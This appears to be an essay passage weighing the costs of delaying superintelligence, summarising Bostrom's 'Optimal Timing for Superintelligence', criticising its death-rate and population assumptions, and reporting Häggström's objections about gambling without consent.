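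If drug trials can't start until the AI exists, delaying AI by a year makes every later cure a year late, however long the trials take. This weakens a reply that safety advocates sometimes give, that a short delay in AI would hardly matter because new drugs need years of trials anyway. A better reply is that many cures may not need the most powerful models, so researchers could keep working on them during a slowdown.

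| | Acceleration advocates must defend | Safety advocates must defend |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | AI would prevent many deaths, and needs the most powerful models to do it | Weaker AI or ordinary research would prevent most of them anyway |
| Use of the time | A year of safety work would reduce the risk very little | A year would reduce the risk by more than 0.75% × f |
| Rivals | Others would carry on, so the danger would remain | Others would stop too, or are too far behind to matter |
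| Who counts | Mainly the people alive now | Future people count too, unless the year cuts the risk enough without them |

Nick Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to spread the fear of superintelligence, has now written a more detailed version of the case for speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a friendly superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. A 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years, slightly more than 40. So if the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would lengthen existing people's lives on average unless the chance that it killed everyone was above about 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years,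 the limit would be about 33 per cent.

He also asks how long people should wait. Waiting makes sense as long as safety work lowers the risk fast enough to outweigh the deaths in the meantime. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is a few years or less. A long wait is unnecessary if safety work is very quick and achieves little if it is very slow. He thinks the best time to pause is after the system exists but before its makers release it widely, because researchers can then study it directly. That would support some of what safety advocates want, but not a long halt now.

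Bostrom's choice of death rate makes short delays look too harmful. To match 40 years of remaining life, he assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, which is 200 million people in the first year. He also gives the actual number of deaths, 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. The rates differ because most people alive now are young and will die much later. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about eight months with his death rate and about 11 years with the real one. The second figure would be somewhat lower if it allowed for the death rate rising as the people now alive get older.

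The result also depends on whom Bostrom counts. His earlier work gave enormous weight to future generations, but here he leaves them out and says so in his subtitle. Adding just the people who would be born in the next 1,000 years, at today's 130 million a year, would lower the break-even figure in the simple formula from 0.75% × f to about 0.04% × f. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also warns that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

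Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte and bailey, because Bostrom can answer any critic by saying that he only did the calculations. The accusation has some merit, since Bostrom says that his analysis supports no particular policy and then sums up its practical upshot as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Häggström also thinks that most people would refuse a gamble like this even for a life of 1,000 years, and that nobody should take it for them without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

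Bostrom's models partly allow for the first objection, since one version assumes that people value extra centuries less than their next few decades, which makes the best delays longer. He doesn't answer the objection about consent, but it also applies to a pause, because nobody has asked people who are old or gravely ill, and they have the most to lose from waiting.

Both sides could make their cases easier to check. An acceleration advocate could name a disease, say which models researchers need to cure it, and give a date. A safety advocate could say what researchers would do with an extra year and which test results would show that the risk had fallen enough to justify the wait.
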